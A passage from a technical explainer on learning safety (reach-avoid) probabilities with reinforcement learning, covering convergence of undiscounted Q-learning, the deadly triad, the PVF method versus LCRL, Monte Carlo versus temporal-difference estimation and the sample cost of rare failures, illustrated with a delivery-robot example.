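Chang and Bansal then measure errors relative to these times. Their weighted norm is the largest value, over all states and actions, of the error divided by *T*(*s*). Call it *M*, so that the error in each state is at most *M T*(*s*). A Bellman update replaces the error in a state with, at most, an average of the errors in the states that may follow it. Taking the best action doesn't make this worse, because the maximum of a list can't change by more than its most-changed entry. Since a step uses up one unit of time, the average remaining time after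 it is at most *T*(*s*) − 1. The new error is therefore at most *M* (*T*(*s*) − 1), and dividing by *T*(*s*) gives

$$\frac{\text{new error in } s}{T(s)} \;\le\; \left(1 - \frac{1}{T(s)}\right) M$$

The whole table thus contracts towards the right answer by a factor of at most 1 − 1/max *T* per round.

The weights matter for states that can't end the run in one step. Suppose the robot must first stand up, which takes one step and always leaves it steady. After an update, the error for standing up equals the old error for steady, so the largest unweighted error may not shrink. But *T* is 68.3 for standing up and 67.3 for steady, so the same error gets slightly less weight for standing up than for steady.

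For the delivery robot the factor is 1 − 1/67.3, or 0.985, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 154 rounds. The half-speed robot from the first section has a *T* of 134 from steady and needs about twice as many rounds, although its chance of delivery is the same. Without a discount, the robot's slowness delays the answer but no longer distorts it. Safer behaviour can also delay convergence. If the robot can crouch when it wobbles, it falls less often, so its runs last longer and *T* from steady rises to 84.2.

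Quasar doesn't have the transition probabilities needed for the exact update, so it computes its target from a single observed next state. This target is right on average but noisy. Every estimate is a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it stays in that range and the noise is at most 1 in size. The noise averages out under the usual conditions for Q-learning. Every state-action pair must keep being visited, which the random actions ensure, and the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Once all the errors are below some bound, the contraction pulls them towards a smaller bound, and the averaged noise eventually becomes too small to prevent this. Repeating the argument shows that the errors converge to 0 with probability 1.

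With no end components, a policy that is greedy for the correct values is also optimal, so the tie between waiting and walking can't arise. Chang and Bansal prove that Quasar's greedy policy eventually becomes optimal and remains optimal. They also prove convergence for a variant that replays each episode backwards, and the speed of this variant matters when rewards are sparse.

The theorem doesn't give the number of samples needed, since 0.985 is the factor for exact rounds and noisy updates converge more slowly. It also applies only when values are stored in a table. If a system has end components, they have to be collapsed first, as Chang and Bansal did for three of their nine benchmark models. They name learning without this collapsing as the most pressing next step.

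### What shortest-path theory already covered

The expected time to termination has a longer history in the stochastic shortest path problem, in which an agent tries to reach a terminal state at the lowest expected undiscounted cost. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) reviews the theory, most of it due to Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis. A policy is proper if it reaches the terminal state with certainty. If all policies are proper, the update is a contraction, so repeating it converges to a unique solution. If some aren't, there is still a unique solution, provided that each improper policy has infinite cost from at least one state.

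A positive cost for staying can make estimates converge even when the update isn't a contraction. For example, an agent in the only non-terminal state can leave at a cost of 2 or stay at a cost of 1. If two estimates of the total cost are both below 1, staying has the lower estimated total, so an update adds 1 to each. The gap between them doesn't shrink, so the update isn't a contraction. But the estimates keep rising until leaving has the lower total, and both end at 2. The delivery robot's wait action has a cost of zero, so updates don't move its estimates away from the wrong solution.

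Discounting is a special case of this theory. Multiplying future rewards by γ has the same effect as ending the run with probability 1 − γ at each step. The expected time to termination, *T*, is then 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − 1/*T* equals γ. The delivery robot's factor of 0.985 acts like a discount factor, but it affects only the speed of learning, not the result.

The same theory shows when it is safe to stop. Hansen bounds the remaining error by the largest change another round would make, multiplied by the expected number of steps to termination, which is 67.3 for the delivery robot. If a program starts at 0 and stops when a round changes no estimate by more than 0.001, its final estimate for steady is about 0.60, nearly 0.07 too low. Small updates are therefore weak evidence of convergence when runs are long.

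Chang and Bansal argue that shortest-path results don't carry over to safety probabilities, because there may be no policy that reaches the target with certainty and because path length doesn't matter. In their example, two actions reach the target with probabilities 1/2 and 3/4 and otherwise fail, so no policy is proper if "terminal" means "target".

But Hansen's definition also allows negative costs, so we can convert the problem by merging the delivered and fallen states into one terminal state and giving delivery a cost of −1. Without end components, every policy reaches this state with certainty, and the policy's expected cost is the negative of its probability of delivery, so the older theory applies. *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (Yu, 2014), which covers problems with one or two players, already listed undiscounted Q-learning as known to converge when play always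 terminates. Chang and Bansal's claim to the first such guarantee without a model is therefore doubtful, although their direct proof for probabilities is useful.

When play may go on forever, Q-learning was known to converge if the Bellman equation has only one solution and the estimates stay bounded. Yu proved that they stay bounded under fairly broad conditions. Estimates of safety probabilities are bounded anyway, so only the uniqueness of the solution is in question. Yu's conditions exclude games in which optimal play can go on forever without penalty, as it can when waiting carries no penalty.

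### Pulling the estimates towards zero

What can a learner do if it has neither a clock nor a reliable way to collapse end components? Baldan and colleagues propose shrinking every estimate slightly at each round:

$$x_{n+1} = (1-\beta_n)\,[\,x_n + \alpha_n\,(f_n(x_n) - x_n)\,]$$

Here $x_n$ is the table, $f_n$ is the Bellman update with the transition probabilities estimated so far, $\alpha_n$ is the step size and $\beta_n$ is the amount of shrinking. The $\beta_n$ must go to 0 so that the shrinking doesn't bias the final answer, but they must sum to infinity so that it can undo an overestimate however late it arises. The shrinking works like a discount that gradually disappears. Under suitable conditions, the table converges to the least solution from any starting point, even when there are end components.

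For the delivery robot with the wait action, using exact updates, $\alpha_n = 1$ and $\beta_n = 1/n$, a table that starts at 1 soon drops below 2/3 and then climbs back toward it, reaching 0.62 after 1,000 rounds and 0.66 after 10,000. It converges to the right answer, but far more slowly than the plain update does without the wait action.

The original method updated every state in every round, which is impractical for large systems. *Computing Fixpoints of Learned Functions* (Baldan, Gurke and colleagues, 2026) extends it to updates of one state at a time and to step sizes that decrease to 0, as long as the shrinking of the estimates fades faster than the step size. The extended method still needs estimated transition probabilities. Baldan, Gurke and colleagues point out that existing convergence proofs for Q-learning either assume a single solution or show convergence to some solution,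 and don't address convergence to the least one.

Lee and Ryu (2023), in *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring*, arrived at a related method while looking for speed. Anchored value iteration mixes each updated table with the starting table:

$$U^k = \beta_k\,U^0 + (1-\beta_k)\,\mathcal{T}U^{k-1}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{1}{k+1} \text{ when } \gamma = 1$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the exact Bellman update. They prove that if the first update lowers no estimate, the Bellman error after *k* rounds is at most 1/(*k* + 1) times the starting table's distance from any solution above it. The Bellman error is the largest change that another update would make. No method that builds its tables from combinations of earlier updates can guarantee a better rate at γ = 1 for every system. Plain updates have no such guarantee.

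The method converges to a solution, but it may be the wrong one. For example, if the estimates for the robot that can wait start at 1, the estimate for steady stays at 1. Starting at 0 removes the anchor term, and the update becomes Baldan and colleagues' with $\alpha_n = 1$. The tables then never exceed the least solution, so for delivery they can only converge to the right answer.

An estimate can also be inaccurate even when its Bellman error is low. After 1,000 anchored rounds starting from 0, the delivery robot's Bellman error is below 0.0007, but its estimate is still 0.044 too low. Plain updates from 0 would have been correct to several decimal places by then. Anchoring protects against the worst systems but is a poor choice for an easy one like this. Lee and Ryu leave a sample-based version to future work.

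### Estimates that grow without limit

So far, the estimates have been stored in a table, where they stay between 0 and 1 if they start there. When a neural network or another function with shared parameters replaces the table, the estimates can exceed 1 and keep growing, even if the Bellman equation has only one solution and every run ends quickly.

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain this with an example that Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised. One state leads to another, and no reward is available anywhere, so both values are 0. The learner has a single parameter, *w*, and estimates the first state's value as *w* and the second's as 2*w*. Setting *w* to 0 would be exactly right. Suppose the learner updates only the first state. Its target is γ × 2*w*, so

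$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = [\,1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,]\,w$$

With a step size of 0.1 and no discount, each update multiplies *w* by 1.1. After 50 updates, *w* has grown about 117-fold. If it started at 0.01, the estimates for two states with no chance of success are now 1.17 and 2.35. The estimates keep growing because raising the first one toward its target raises the target by twice as much.

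The same growth occurs with any discount factor above 1/2. At 0.99, the growth over 50 updates is about 107-fold, compared with 117-fold without discounting. Preventing it would require a discount factor of 1/2 or less, and a success ten steps away would then count less than a thousandth as much as an immediate one.

This growth comes from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which researchers call the deadly triad. Off-policy learning means training on data with a different mix of states from the one the evaluated policy would produce. Deep Q-networks have all three components, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that neural networks aren't required, since Leemon Baird's 1995 seven-state example, mentioned in the first section, uses only a linear formula.

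On-policy data would fix the example. Suppose each step from the second state has a 0.1 probability of ending the run and otherwise leads back to the same state. The learner then visits that state ten times per run on average. Each visit lowers *w* by about 4% at the same step size, and together these visits outweigh the 10% rise from the single visit to the first state. If the learner instead samples the two states equally often, *w* still grows. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that on-policy data can guarantee convergence to a good approximation with a linear formula. This guarantee doesn't extend to every network. *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example of divergence with on-policy data.

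It is also hard to use only on-policy data for safety learning, because designers often want to reuse old data from a replay buffer, show the learner more failures than the policy would produce, or learn about a cautious policy from data collected by an adventurous one. Each of these changes the mix of states the learner trains on.

Target networks slow the growth but don't necessarily stop it. If the learner computes its targets from a frozen copy of *w* and refreshes the copy every ten updates, *w* grows about 12-fold over 50 updates instead of 117-fold. Waiting longer between copies doesn't stop the growth either, because *w* then reaches twice its old value before the next copy.

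Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) prove in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* that a target network with a well-chosen update frequency can guarantee convergence, even with off-policy data and nonlinear networks, under what they call mild regularity conditions. The example must violate those conditions, since no update frequency makes it converge. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) also gives convergent algorithms that use target networks with off-policy data, but only for linear formulas and for discounted or average rewards, whereas a safety probability is an undiscounted total.

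In practice the growth is often temporary. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of the deep Q-network on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. The discount factor was 0.99 and rewards were at most 1 in size, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates above that limit at some point. Target networks made this much rarer, as did using several steps of real rewards before bootstrapping. Larger networks made it more common, which the researchers had not expected. Estimates often passed a million and then came back down, and none became infinite.

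These results are only partly reassuring for safety probabilities. A run counted as unstable in the experiment only if it produced an impossible estimate, so an estimate of 0.95 for a state whose true probability is 0.6 would not have counted. Undiscounted learning with a network worked for Fontanari and colleagues, but Chang and Bansal's theorem doesn't cover networks, so the support for this practice is mainly experimental.

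Restricting the network's output to the range from 0 to 1 rules out impossible probabilities but doesn't make the estimates correct. If both estimates in the example are capped at 1 and *w* again starts at 0.01, *w* grows as before until the second state's estimate reaches the cap, after about 42 updates. The first state's estimate then moves towards 1 as well. After 100 updates the estimates are 0.999 and 1, although neither state has any chance of success. The cap also makes the error harder to notice, because an uncapped network would have predicted a probability of several hundred. The cap doesn't help with end components either, since every wrong solution for the robot that can wait is already between 2/3 and 1.

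## Estimating the safety probability of a fixed policy

Learning the safety probability of a fixed policy is a prediction problem. The goal is to estimate how likely the policy is to finish the task before it fails, starting from a given state. A monitor needs this probability for its backup controller. Fontanari and colleagues call their learned version the Probabilistic reach-avoid Value Function (PVF).

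The program picks a random starting state and runs the policy until the system reaches the target set, enters the failure set or runs out of time. After many runs, it stores every pair of consecutive states, *x* and *x′*. It doesn't need to store actions or rewards with each pair, because the policy's choices already affect how *x* leads to *x′*. The method therefore requires only a simulator and a way to check whether a state is in either set.

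Training goes through the stored pairs in random batches. For each pair, it moves the network's output at *x* towards 0 if *x* is in the failure set, towards 1 if *x* is in the target set, and otherwise towards the target network's output at *x′*. It stops when a full pass through the data barely changes the network's weights. Small updates are weak evidence of convergence when runs are long, as the previous section showed.

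The rule checks *x* but not *x′*, so an implementation must also store the state that ends a run as an *x*. Otherwise, the labels 0 and 1 come only from runs that started inside one of the two sets. Checking *x′* as well, as in the delivery robot's table in the first section, avoids this problem.

The data come from the same policy that the network evaluates. This largely removes off-policy learning, one of the three components of the deadly triad.

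### Why there is only one answer

If every run eventually ends, as PVF assumes, the undiscounted Bellman equation has only one bounded solution once failure and success are set to their known values.

To see why, suppose there were two solutions, and let *D* be the difference between them. *D* is 0 in the target and failure sets, where both solutions have the known values. Everywhere else, *D*(*x*) is the average of *D* over the next states. Applying this *k* times gives an average over the states that the system may be in after *k* steps. Runs that have ended contribute 0, and the others contribute at most *M*, the largest size of *D*, so

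$$|D(x)| \le M\;\mathbb{P}\,[\,\text{the run from } x \text{ has not ended after } k \text{ steps}\,]$$

The probability on the right goes to 0 as *k* grows, so *D* is 0 everywhere. For the delivery robot, about 1.1% of runs from steady are still going after 300 steps, so two solutions between 0 and 1 can differ at steady by at most 0.011. This bound shrinks as *k* grows.

The assumption can't be weakened, because if runs from some states have a positive chance of never ending, adding a multiple of that chance to one solution gives another. Tkachev and Abate prove that, for continuous dynamics and a closed and bounded set of undecided states, the solution is not unique exactly when that set contains a region the system never leaves.

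### Cutting runs short

Simulations have to stop eventually, even if the robot has neither delivered nor fallen. With PVF, stopping an unfinished run doesn't shorten the horizon of the learned probability, because the target for the run's last stored pair is the network's estimate for the final state. Other runs that pass through similar states provide the data for that estimate.

For the delivery robot, even single-step runs would be enough, as long as some start steady and others start wobbling. The stored pairs would still show how often each state leads to each of the others, and the Bellman equation would still give 2/3 and 1/3.

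It is a mistake to count a run that reaches the cutoff as either a failure or a success. With runs of 100 steps from steady, counting unfinished runs as failures gives 0.52, and counting them as successes gives 0.74. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes treating them as failures as a common mistake. After correcting it, they trained a policy on 200-step Hopper episodes that learned to hop for at least a million steps. They used a discount, but the same correction applies without one.

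*rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for reinforcement learning, also distinguishes runs that truly end from runs that are cut short. The next-state value is zero if the run ended, but it must be supplied separately if the run was cut short, because the next entry in the data store belongs to a different episode.

Cutting runs short works only if the training data cover the states where the runs stop. In the Hopper experiment, Fontanari and colleagues started the robot anywhere from 60 metres before the finish line to 10 metres past it. If every short run had started 60 metres before it, the network would have had to extrapolate the values near the finish.

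### Accuracy against a worst-case method

Fontanari and colleagues compared PVF with Lipschitz Continuous Reachability Learning (LCRL), a worst-case method from *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024). LCRL trains a controller against an adversary that chooses the disturbances. A run's score depends on how far it gets inside the target set and how close it comes to failing on the way, and a positive score means success. LCRL multiplies these margins by a discount factor, which shrinks them but can't change their sign, so in theory discounting doesn't affect which states count as safe.

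Both methods evaluated the same policy in each experiment. In the drone race, LCRL had learned this policy. LCRL struggled to learn a policy for Hopper, so the researchers supplied one and had LCRL learn only the worst disturbances. They tested the networks on 1,000 states per system, using 4,000 simulated runs from each state to decide whether the true success probability was at least 0.99. PVF raised an alarm when its estimate was below 0.99, and LCRL raised one when its score was below 0.

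PVF had fewer false alarms and missed fewer failures than LCRL on both systems. In the drone race, LCRL missed as few failures as PVF only at alarm thresholds above 0.1, where its false-alarm rate exceeded 6%. On Hopper, PVF had almost no false alarms. The best training runs of both methods missed about the same number of failures there, so the four-percentage-point gap between their medians is partly due to LCRL's variation between runs.

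The drone race was a harsh test for LCRL because the other drone's acceleration could vary by up to 2 m/s², compared with 0.1 m/s² in LCRL's original experiment. Li and colleagues had warned that their network often settles on a poor solution, so they added a separate certification step. In their simulations, every run from a certified starting state succeeded. Fontanari and colleagues tested the network without this step, so their results don't show how PVF compares with the complete method.

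PVF was also slower:

| Mean time | LCRL | PVF data collection | PVF training | PVF total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone race | 3,175 s | 677 s | 9,367 s | 10,044 s |
| Hopper | 361 s | 7,145 s | 23,502 s | 30,647 s |

PVF took about three times as long as LCRL in the drone race and 85 times as long on Hopper. LCRL was fast on Hopper partly because it didn't have to learn a policy, but more time didn't improve its results. Fontanari and colleagues attribute most of PVF's time to its large datasets and think smaller ones might work, but haven't tested this.

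### Leaving out the target set

Another Hopper test had no target set. The training target was 0 after a fall and the network's own estimate for the next state otherwise. An episode counted as a failure if Hopper fell within 500 steps.

The network classed every state as unsafe. This was correct for 74.6% of the test states and wrong for the 23.6% that were safe. The simulated runs were inconclusive for the remaining 1.8%.

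Fontanari and colleagues explain that falls were the only outside signal, so training could only push the estimates towards failure. The equation supports this explanation. Because 0 everywhere satisfies it, a network that always outputs 0 has no training error, however many safe runs the data contain. With a target set, the same network would have an error at every target state.

But zero may also have been the correct value for what the network was trained to estimate. The recursion has no time limit, so it describes the chance of never falling, while the test measured survival over 500 steps. If the patrolling robot fell in only one wobble out of 10,000, its chance of surviving 500 steps would be above 0.999, but its chance of never falling would still be 0. The experiment doesn't show which explanation applies to Hopper, because nobody established whether Hopper could stay upright forever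 under the simulated disturbances.

Learning survival without a target set may therefore still be possible, because including the remaining time in the state would supply the missing value of 1. The test also provides little evidence about safety critics in normal use, since those usually have a discount.

### Using the estimate in a monitor

In the Hopper monitoring experiment from the first section, the monitor simulated 100 possible next states at each step and averaged PVF's estimates for the cautious policy over them. A real robot would need a simulator fast enough to do this between steps.

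At the noise level used in training, the monitor prevented about 70% of the fast policy's failures. At a lower noise level, it raised the average number of successes per 100 runs from 97.1 to 99.1. This was the only case in which the average reached 99, the number expected from the threshold of 0.99.

The researchers plausibly attribute the shortfall to the fast policy reaching states that were rare in the training data. But even a perfect estimate wouldn't have guaranteed 99 successes, because the threshold limits the risk at each step, and this risk can add up over a run. Suppose each step of the fast policy has a 1% chance of toppling the robot and otherwise leads to a state from which the cautious policy is certain to succeed. The average over the next states is then exactly 0.99, so the monitor never intervenes. After ten such steps, the chance that the robot is still upright is only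 0.90.

### Learning from final outcomes instead

A simpler method, Monte Carlo regression, labels every state in a run after the run ends, using 1 for success and 0 for failure. A network trained on these labels learns the same probability. The labels don't depend on the network's estimates, so this method avoids the multiple solutions and runaway growth described in the previous section.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the usual reasons for preferring temporal-difference learning to Monte Carlo are that it doesn't have to wait for runs to end and its targets are less noisy. However, these targets are biased while the estimates they contain are still wrong, whereas Monte Carlo labels are right on average.

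The difference in noise can be large. From steady, the delivery robot's final outcome has a variance of 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.222. If the next state's value is already correct, the temporal-difference target is 2/3 in 98% of cases, 1/3 in 1% and 1 in the other 1%, so its variance is 0.0022, a hundred times smaller.

However, this doesn't make the estimate a hundred times better. Suppose all runs start steady, and *D* of them end in delivery and *F* in a fall. Solving the Bellman equation with the observed transition frequencies gives *D*/(*D* + *F*) for steady, which is exactly the Monte Carlo average. The less noisy targets don't help here, because both methods use the same deliveries and falls.

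Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, explain when there is a benefit. They study complete, undiscounted runs with a separate estimate for each state. Temporal-difference learning helps when runs that never visited a state still provide information about the states that follow it. With many runs, the ratio of its mean squared error to Monte Carlo's approaches

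$$C(s) = \text{average over later states } s' \text{ of } \frac{\text{expected visits to } s' \text{ after the run has visited } s}{\text{expected visits to } s' \text{ in total}}$$

The average gives more weight to later states that the system visits often and whose next step is more uncertain. For the delivery robot starting steady, *C* is 1 for steady and 0.75 for wobbling. Suppose instead that the robot starts in one of 100 equally likely postures, each of which always leads to steady. Monte Carlo estimates the value of a posture from 1% of the runs, while temporal-difference learning uses all of them. *C* is then 0.01, so the mean squared error of temporal-difference learning is a hundred times smaller than that of Monte Carlo.

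Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, find a similar pattern when estimates are updated repeatedly from fresh data. In the long run, the variance of temporal-difference learning is no higher than Monte Carlo's but can equal it. Their proof assumes discounted rewards and a table of values.

With a neural network, sharing information between states can also spread errors. If the network can't represent wobbling properly and estimates its value as 0.5 instead of 1/3, temporal-difference learning settles at 0.75 for steady instead of 2/3. A separate Monte Carlo estimate for steady would be unaffected. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) calls this spread of errors leakage and finds that temporal-difference learning can still do better than Monte Carlo when data are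 scarce.

Experiments with neural networks don't clearly favour either method. Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018), in *TD or not TD*, found that Monte Carlo over a limited horizon did no worse than TD, even with sparse or delayed rewards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a vision-language model to predict whether a robot arm would complete its task, using essentially PVF's targets. The resulting predictions followed the order of events in a run much more closely than those trained on Monte Carlo labels (a score of 0.84 against 0.37), but their mean squared error was higher (0.06 against 0.04).

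Squared error is the more relevant measure for a safety probability, because a correct estimate needn't rise throughout a successful run. The correct estimate for the delivery robot stays at 2/3 while the robot remains steady, then jumps to 1 on delivery. Wu and colleagues wanted a training signal for improving a policy, and the order of events matters more for that purpose.

Unfinished runs are a bigger problem for Monte Carlo. Discarding them can bias the result if failures happen sooner than successes. Hopper may fall within a second but needs much longer to travel 60 metres, so with a short cutoff, the only completed runs that started far from the finish would be falls. *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (2025) avoids this by predicting success within a fixed time window. Its network learns from the time each run took to succeed, and treats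 a failed run as one that hadn't succeeded by the time limit. The prediction is useful when there is a deadline, but it isn't the probability of eventual success.

If complete runs are easy to collect, Monte Carlo regression is a sensible first choice. Temporal-difference learning is more attractive when runs are long or when many starting states soon lead to the same situations. Both conditions may hold in Hopper, but Fontanari and colleagues didn't compare PVF with Monte Carlo regression, so their results don't show how much bootstrapping helped.

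### One policy only

Both methods estimate the success probability of the policy that produced the data, under the disturbances in those data. Crouching doubles a wobbling delivery robot's chance of success, but no number of runs in which the robot never crouches can show this. Fontanari and colleagues call PVF's need for an existing policy its most important limitation, and they plan to learn the policy and the probability together. Until then, a low estimate may mean that success from that state is unlikely under any policy, or only that the current policy is poor.

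## Why sparse rewards require so much exploration

The PVF experiments started with a policy that already worked, and collecting the Hopper data still took about two hours. A learner that has to find its own policy needs far more data, because it sees almost no successes at first and almost no failures later. It may also need many more runs after seeing an outcome before that outcome affects its estimates for early states.

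Most remedies change the training data. They can change how often the learner visits a state without altering that state's safety probability. But if they change how often each outcome follows from the state, they alter the probability too, unless the learner corrects for it.

### Finding a first success

Suppose an untrained patrolling robot picks actions at random and survives each step with probability 0.9. It survives 100 steps with probability 0.9^100, or about once in 37,600 runs. A typical run lasts about ten steps, so the first success takes about 376,000 steps on average. Until then every reward is 0, so Q-values that start at 0 stay at 0 and don't distinguish between actions.

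The problem shrinks quickly as the robot improves. With a per-step success probability of 0.95, it succeeds in one run in 169, and with 0.99, in more than one in three. The problem affects only policy optimisation, because in policy evaluation one in 37,600 is the correct answer for the random policy.

*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect in a minimal model. An agent picks one number per episode, and its reward depends on how close that number is to a target. In the sparse version, the reward is near zero except close to the target. By the paper's formula for the simplest case, an agent that starts four target widths away takes about 46 times as long to get within a tenth of a width of the target as one that starts two widths away. With a dense reward, which gives useful feedback at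 any distance, the ratio is only 1.2.

In the sparse-reward version, a penalty for effort can stop the agent from learning at all. The agent settles on doing almost nothing because it rarely finds the reward that would justify the effort. The model has no value function, and the researchers expect that adding one would ease these difficulties.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) derives a worst-case lower bound on the chance that a single run includes the system's least likely transition. With ten states, two actions, a random action 10% of the time and a smallest transition probability of one half, the bound is about 10^-16. The paper's program still found optimal policies on standard benchmarks with far less data than such a bound suggests.

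### Measuring a rare failure

Once the policy is good, failures become the scarce outcome. If each of *N* independent runs fails with probability *p*, the observed failure rate has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Dividing this by *p* gives the relative error *e*, and solving for *N* gives

$$N = \frac{1-p}{p\,e^2}$$

Estimating the failure probability *p* with a relative error of 10% takes 200 runs for the original delivery robot, which fails in a third of its runs. It takes about 100,000 runs when *p* is 0.001 and about 100 million when *p* is one in a million. The two larger samples each contain about 100 failures, so precision depends on the number of failures rather than the number of runs. Training that cuts the failure rate from 10% to 0.1% reduces the number of failures in 10,000 runs from about 1,000 to about 10.

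Fontanari and colleagues checked PVF with 4,000 runs per state, which gives a relative error of about 16% at a failure probability of 0.01. The same precision at 0.001 would take about 40,000 runs per state, or 40 million for their 1,000 test states. They chose a success threshold of 0.99 partly because checking a higher one would take many more runs.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a more cautious formula, Hoeffding's inequality. It guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ after ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, whatever *p* is. Because it covers every *p*, it requires many more runs than the first formula when failures are rare. Estimating *p* = 0.001 to within 0.0002 with 95% confidence takes 46 million runs by Hoeffding's inequality, but about 100,000 by the first formula.

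No fixed sample size is enough to learn perpetual safety for every system. Perez and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that keeps the system safe forever and one that has a small chance of failure at each step. The probability of staying safe forever is 1 if the system always takes the first action and 0 if it always takes the second. But the learner can't tell the two apart until the second action fails. If that action fails on average once in a million steps, the learner needs to try it about three million times to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

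Palasamudram and colleagues handle this by guessing the smallest transition probability in the system and halving the guess at each stage of training. The guess drops below one in a million at stage 20. The program has no guarantee until the guess is low enough, and it can't detect when that happens.

A critic that restricts the policy can make failures even rarer. In SQRL, an earlier method that Fontanari and colleagues discuss, the critic estimates the risk of the same policy it restricts. SQRL's developers found this critic too pessimistic early in training. If a critic wrongly forbids an action, the learner gets no new data to correct the mistake. SQRL therefore computes its training targets as if the policy were unrestricted, and keeps a separate buffer of recent data.

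*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) also deals with the effects of rare failures. It trains several critics and uses their disagreement to make cautious estimates of safety and reward together. In the main test, on simulated legged robots, the safety signal combined staying upright with forward speed. The trained humanoid fell in an average of 31 out of 1,000 test episodes, compared with 912 for a baseline that estimated safety and reward separately.

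They then reduced the safety signal to 1 for each step upright and 0 for a fall. COP-Q no longer had a safety advantage over this baseline, and its training was particularly unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. With almost every signal equal to 1, the critics' safety estimates barely differed. COP-Q uses a matrix describing how the estimates vary together. When one kind of estimate hardly varies, small errors in the matrix can cause large errors in the correction.

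This weakness of one method doesn't prove that binary signals can't work. The critics also add up the survival rewards, so their estimates are closer to how long the robot stays up than to the probability that it stays up.

### Carrying the outcome back to the start

In a corridor of 76 squares with a target at the end and no way to fail, every correct value is 1. If a learner starts with all estimates at 0 and updates each square's estimate when it leaves that square, the first run changes only the last square's estimate. The second run also changes the estimate for the square before it, so the signal takes 76 runs to reach the start.

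The step size can make this much worse. With a step size of 1/*N* at the *N*th visit, each estimate is the average of all its past targets, including the early zeros. The first square's estimate then takes more than 10^32 runs to reach one half. It takes about 760 runs with a fixed step size of 0.1, and about 5,000 with 1/*N*^0.6, which still satisfies the usual conditions for convergence.

Backward replay removes the delay by storing a whole run and then updating its transitions in reverse order, so each state's target uses the next state's newly updated value. Chang and Bansal compared this with online updates in Quasar, the undiscounted Q-learning algorithm, on nine verification benchmarks, with five random seeds and a limit of 36 hours per run. Both versions used the 1/*N* step size and chose actions uniformly at random.

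The table gives median results for five of the benchmarks. A sample is one simulated transition, and the sample counts are the number of samples taken before the error at the starting state fell below 0.01 and stayed there. Staged-PAC is Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm, which estimates the transition probabilities.

| Benchmark | Fewest steps to target | Correct value | Samples, backward | Samples, online | Final error, Staged-PAC |
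|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabin.3 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3.2 million | 0.007 |
| ij.10 | 9 | 1 | 68 | not reached | 0.11 |
| firewire | 76 | 1 | 215 | not reached | 0.12 |
| pacman | 7 | 0.551 | 10,000 | 15 million | 0.062 |
| csma | 47 | 0.5 | 10 million | not reached | 0.041 |

On firewire, the online version's error was still 1.0 after 280 million samples, although every run reached the target. Backward replay reached an error of 0 within 215 samples. Chang and Bansal attribute the online version's failure to the averaging described above. They didn't test online updates with a step size larger than 1/*N*, so the gap partly reflects that choice.

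Backward replay works well here because the correct value is 1. A state-action pair's first update has a step size of 1, which replaces the old estimate with the update target. After one successful run, the last pair gets a value of 1, the pair before it gets the same value, and so on back to the start. Chang and Bansal prove that all these values are exact if every terminal state the system can reach is a target state. But in that case every policy eventually succeeds, so there is no failure to avoid. Such a benchmark can test how fast the learner propagates values, but it can't test whether the learner finds safe behaviour.

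With the delivery robot, the same sweep would set the estimate for every state in the first run to 1 after a delivery or 0 after a fall. The correct value for steady is 2/3, so the learner still has to average over many runs. Copied values can be wrong even when the correct value at the start is 1. Suppose crouching always saved a wobbling robot and walking on saved it half the time. If the robot walked on in the first run and didn't fall, the sweep would give walking on a value of 1, the same as crouching.

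Averaging can require many samples, as in pacman and csma. Csma needed about 46,000 times as many samples as firewire, although its target is closer. Even for a known policy, estimating a probability of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 complete runs. A ninth benchmark, zeroconf, provides little evidence about learning because its correct value is 0.00002 and the initial estimate of 0 already meets the accuracy target.

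Staged-PAC got its error below 0.01 and kept it there on only two of the nine benchmarks. It needed 28 million samples on one and 930 million on the other, while backward replay needed 5 million and 7 million. But Staged-PAC also produces lower and upper bounds on the answer, which Quasar doesn't, and Chang and Bansal used the midpoint of those bounds as its estimate. A wide interval therefore counts as a large error even if the policy is already optimal. In Palasamudram and colleagues' own tests, good policies appeared at a median of stage 2, but on the benchmark they describe in detail, the bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

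Quasar also assumes a simulator that the learner can reset to the start, and the learner took random actions throughout the experiments. A real robot would fall too often to be trained this way.

Multi-step returns are a compromise between one-step updates and waiting for the final outcome. The target adds the actual rewards from the next *n* steps to the estimate for the state reached. In the 76-square corridor, ten-step returns carry the signal back ten squares per run. Even with the 1/*N* step size, the first square's estimate reaches one half after about 1,200 runs.

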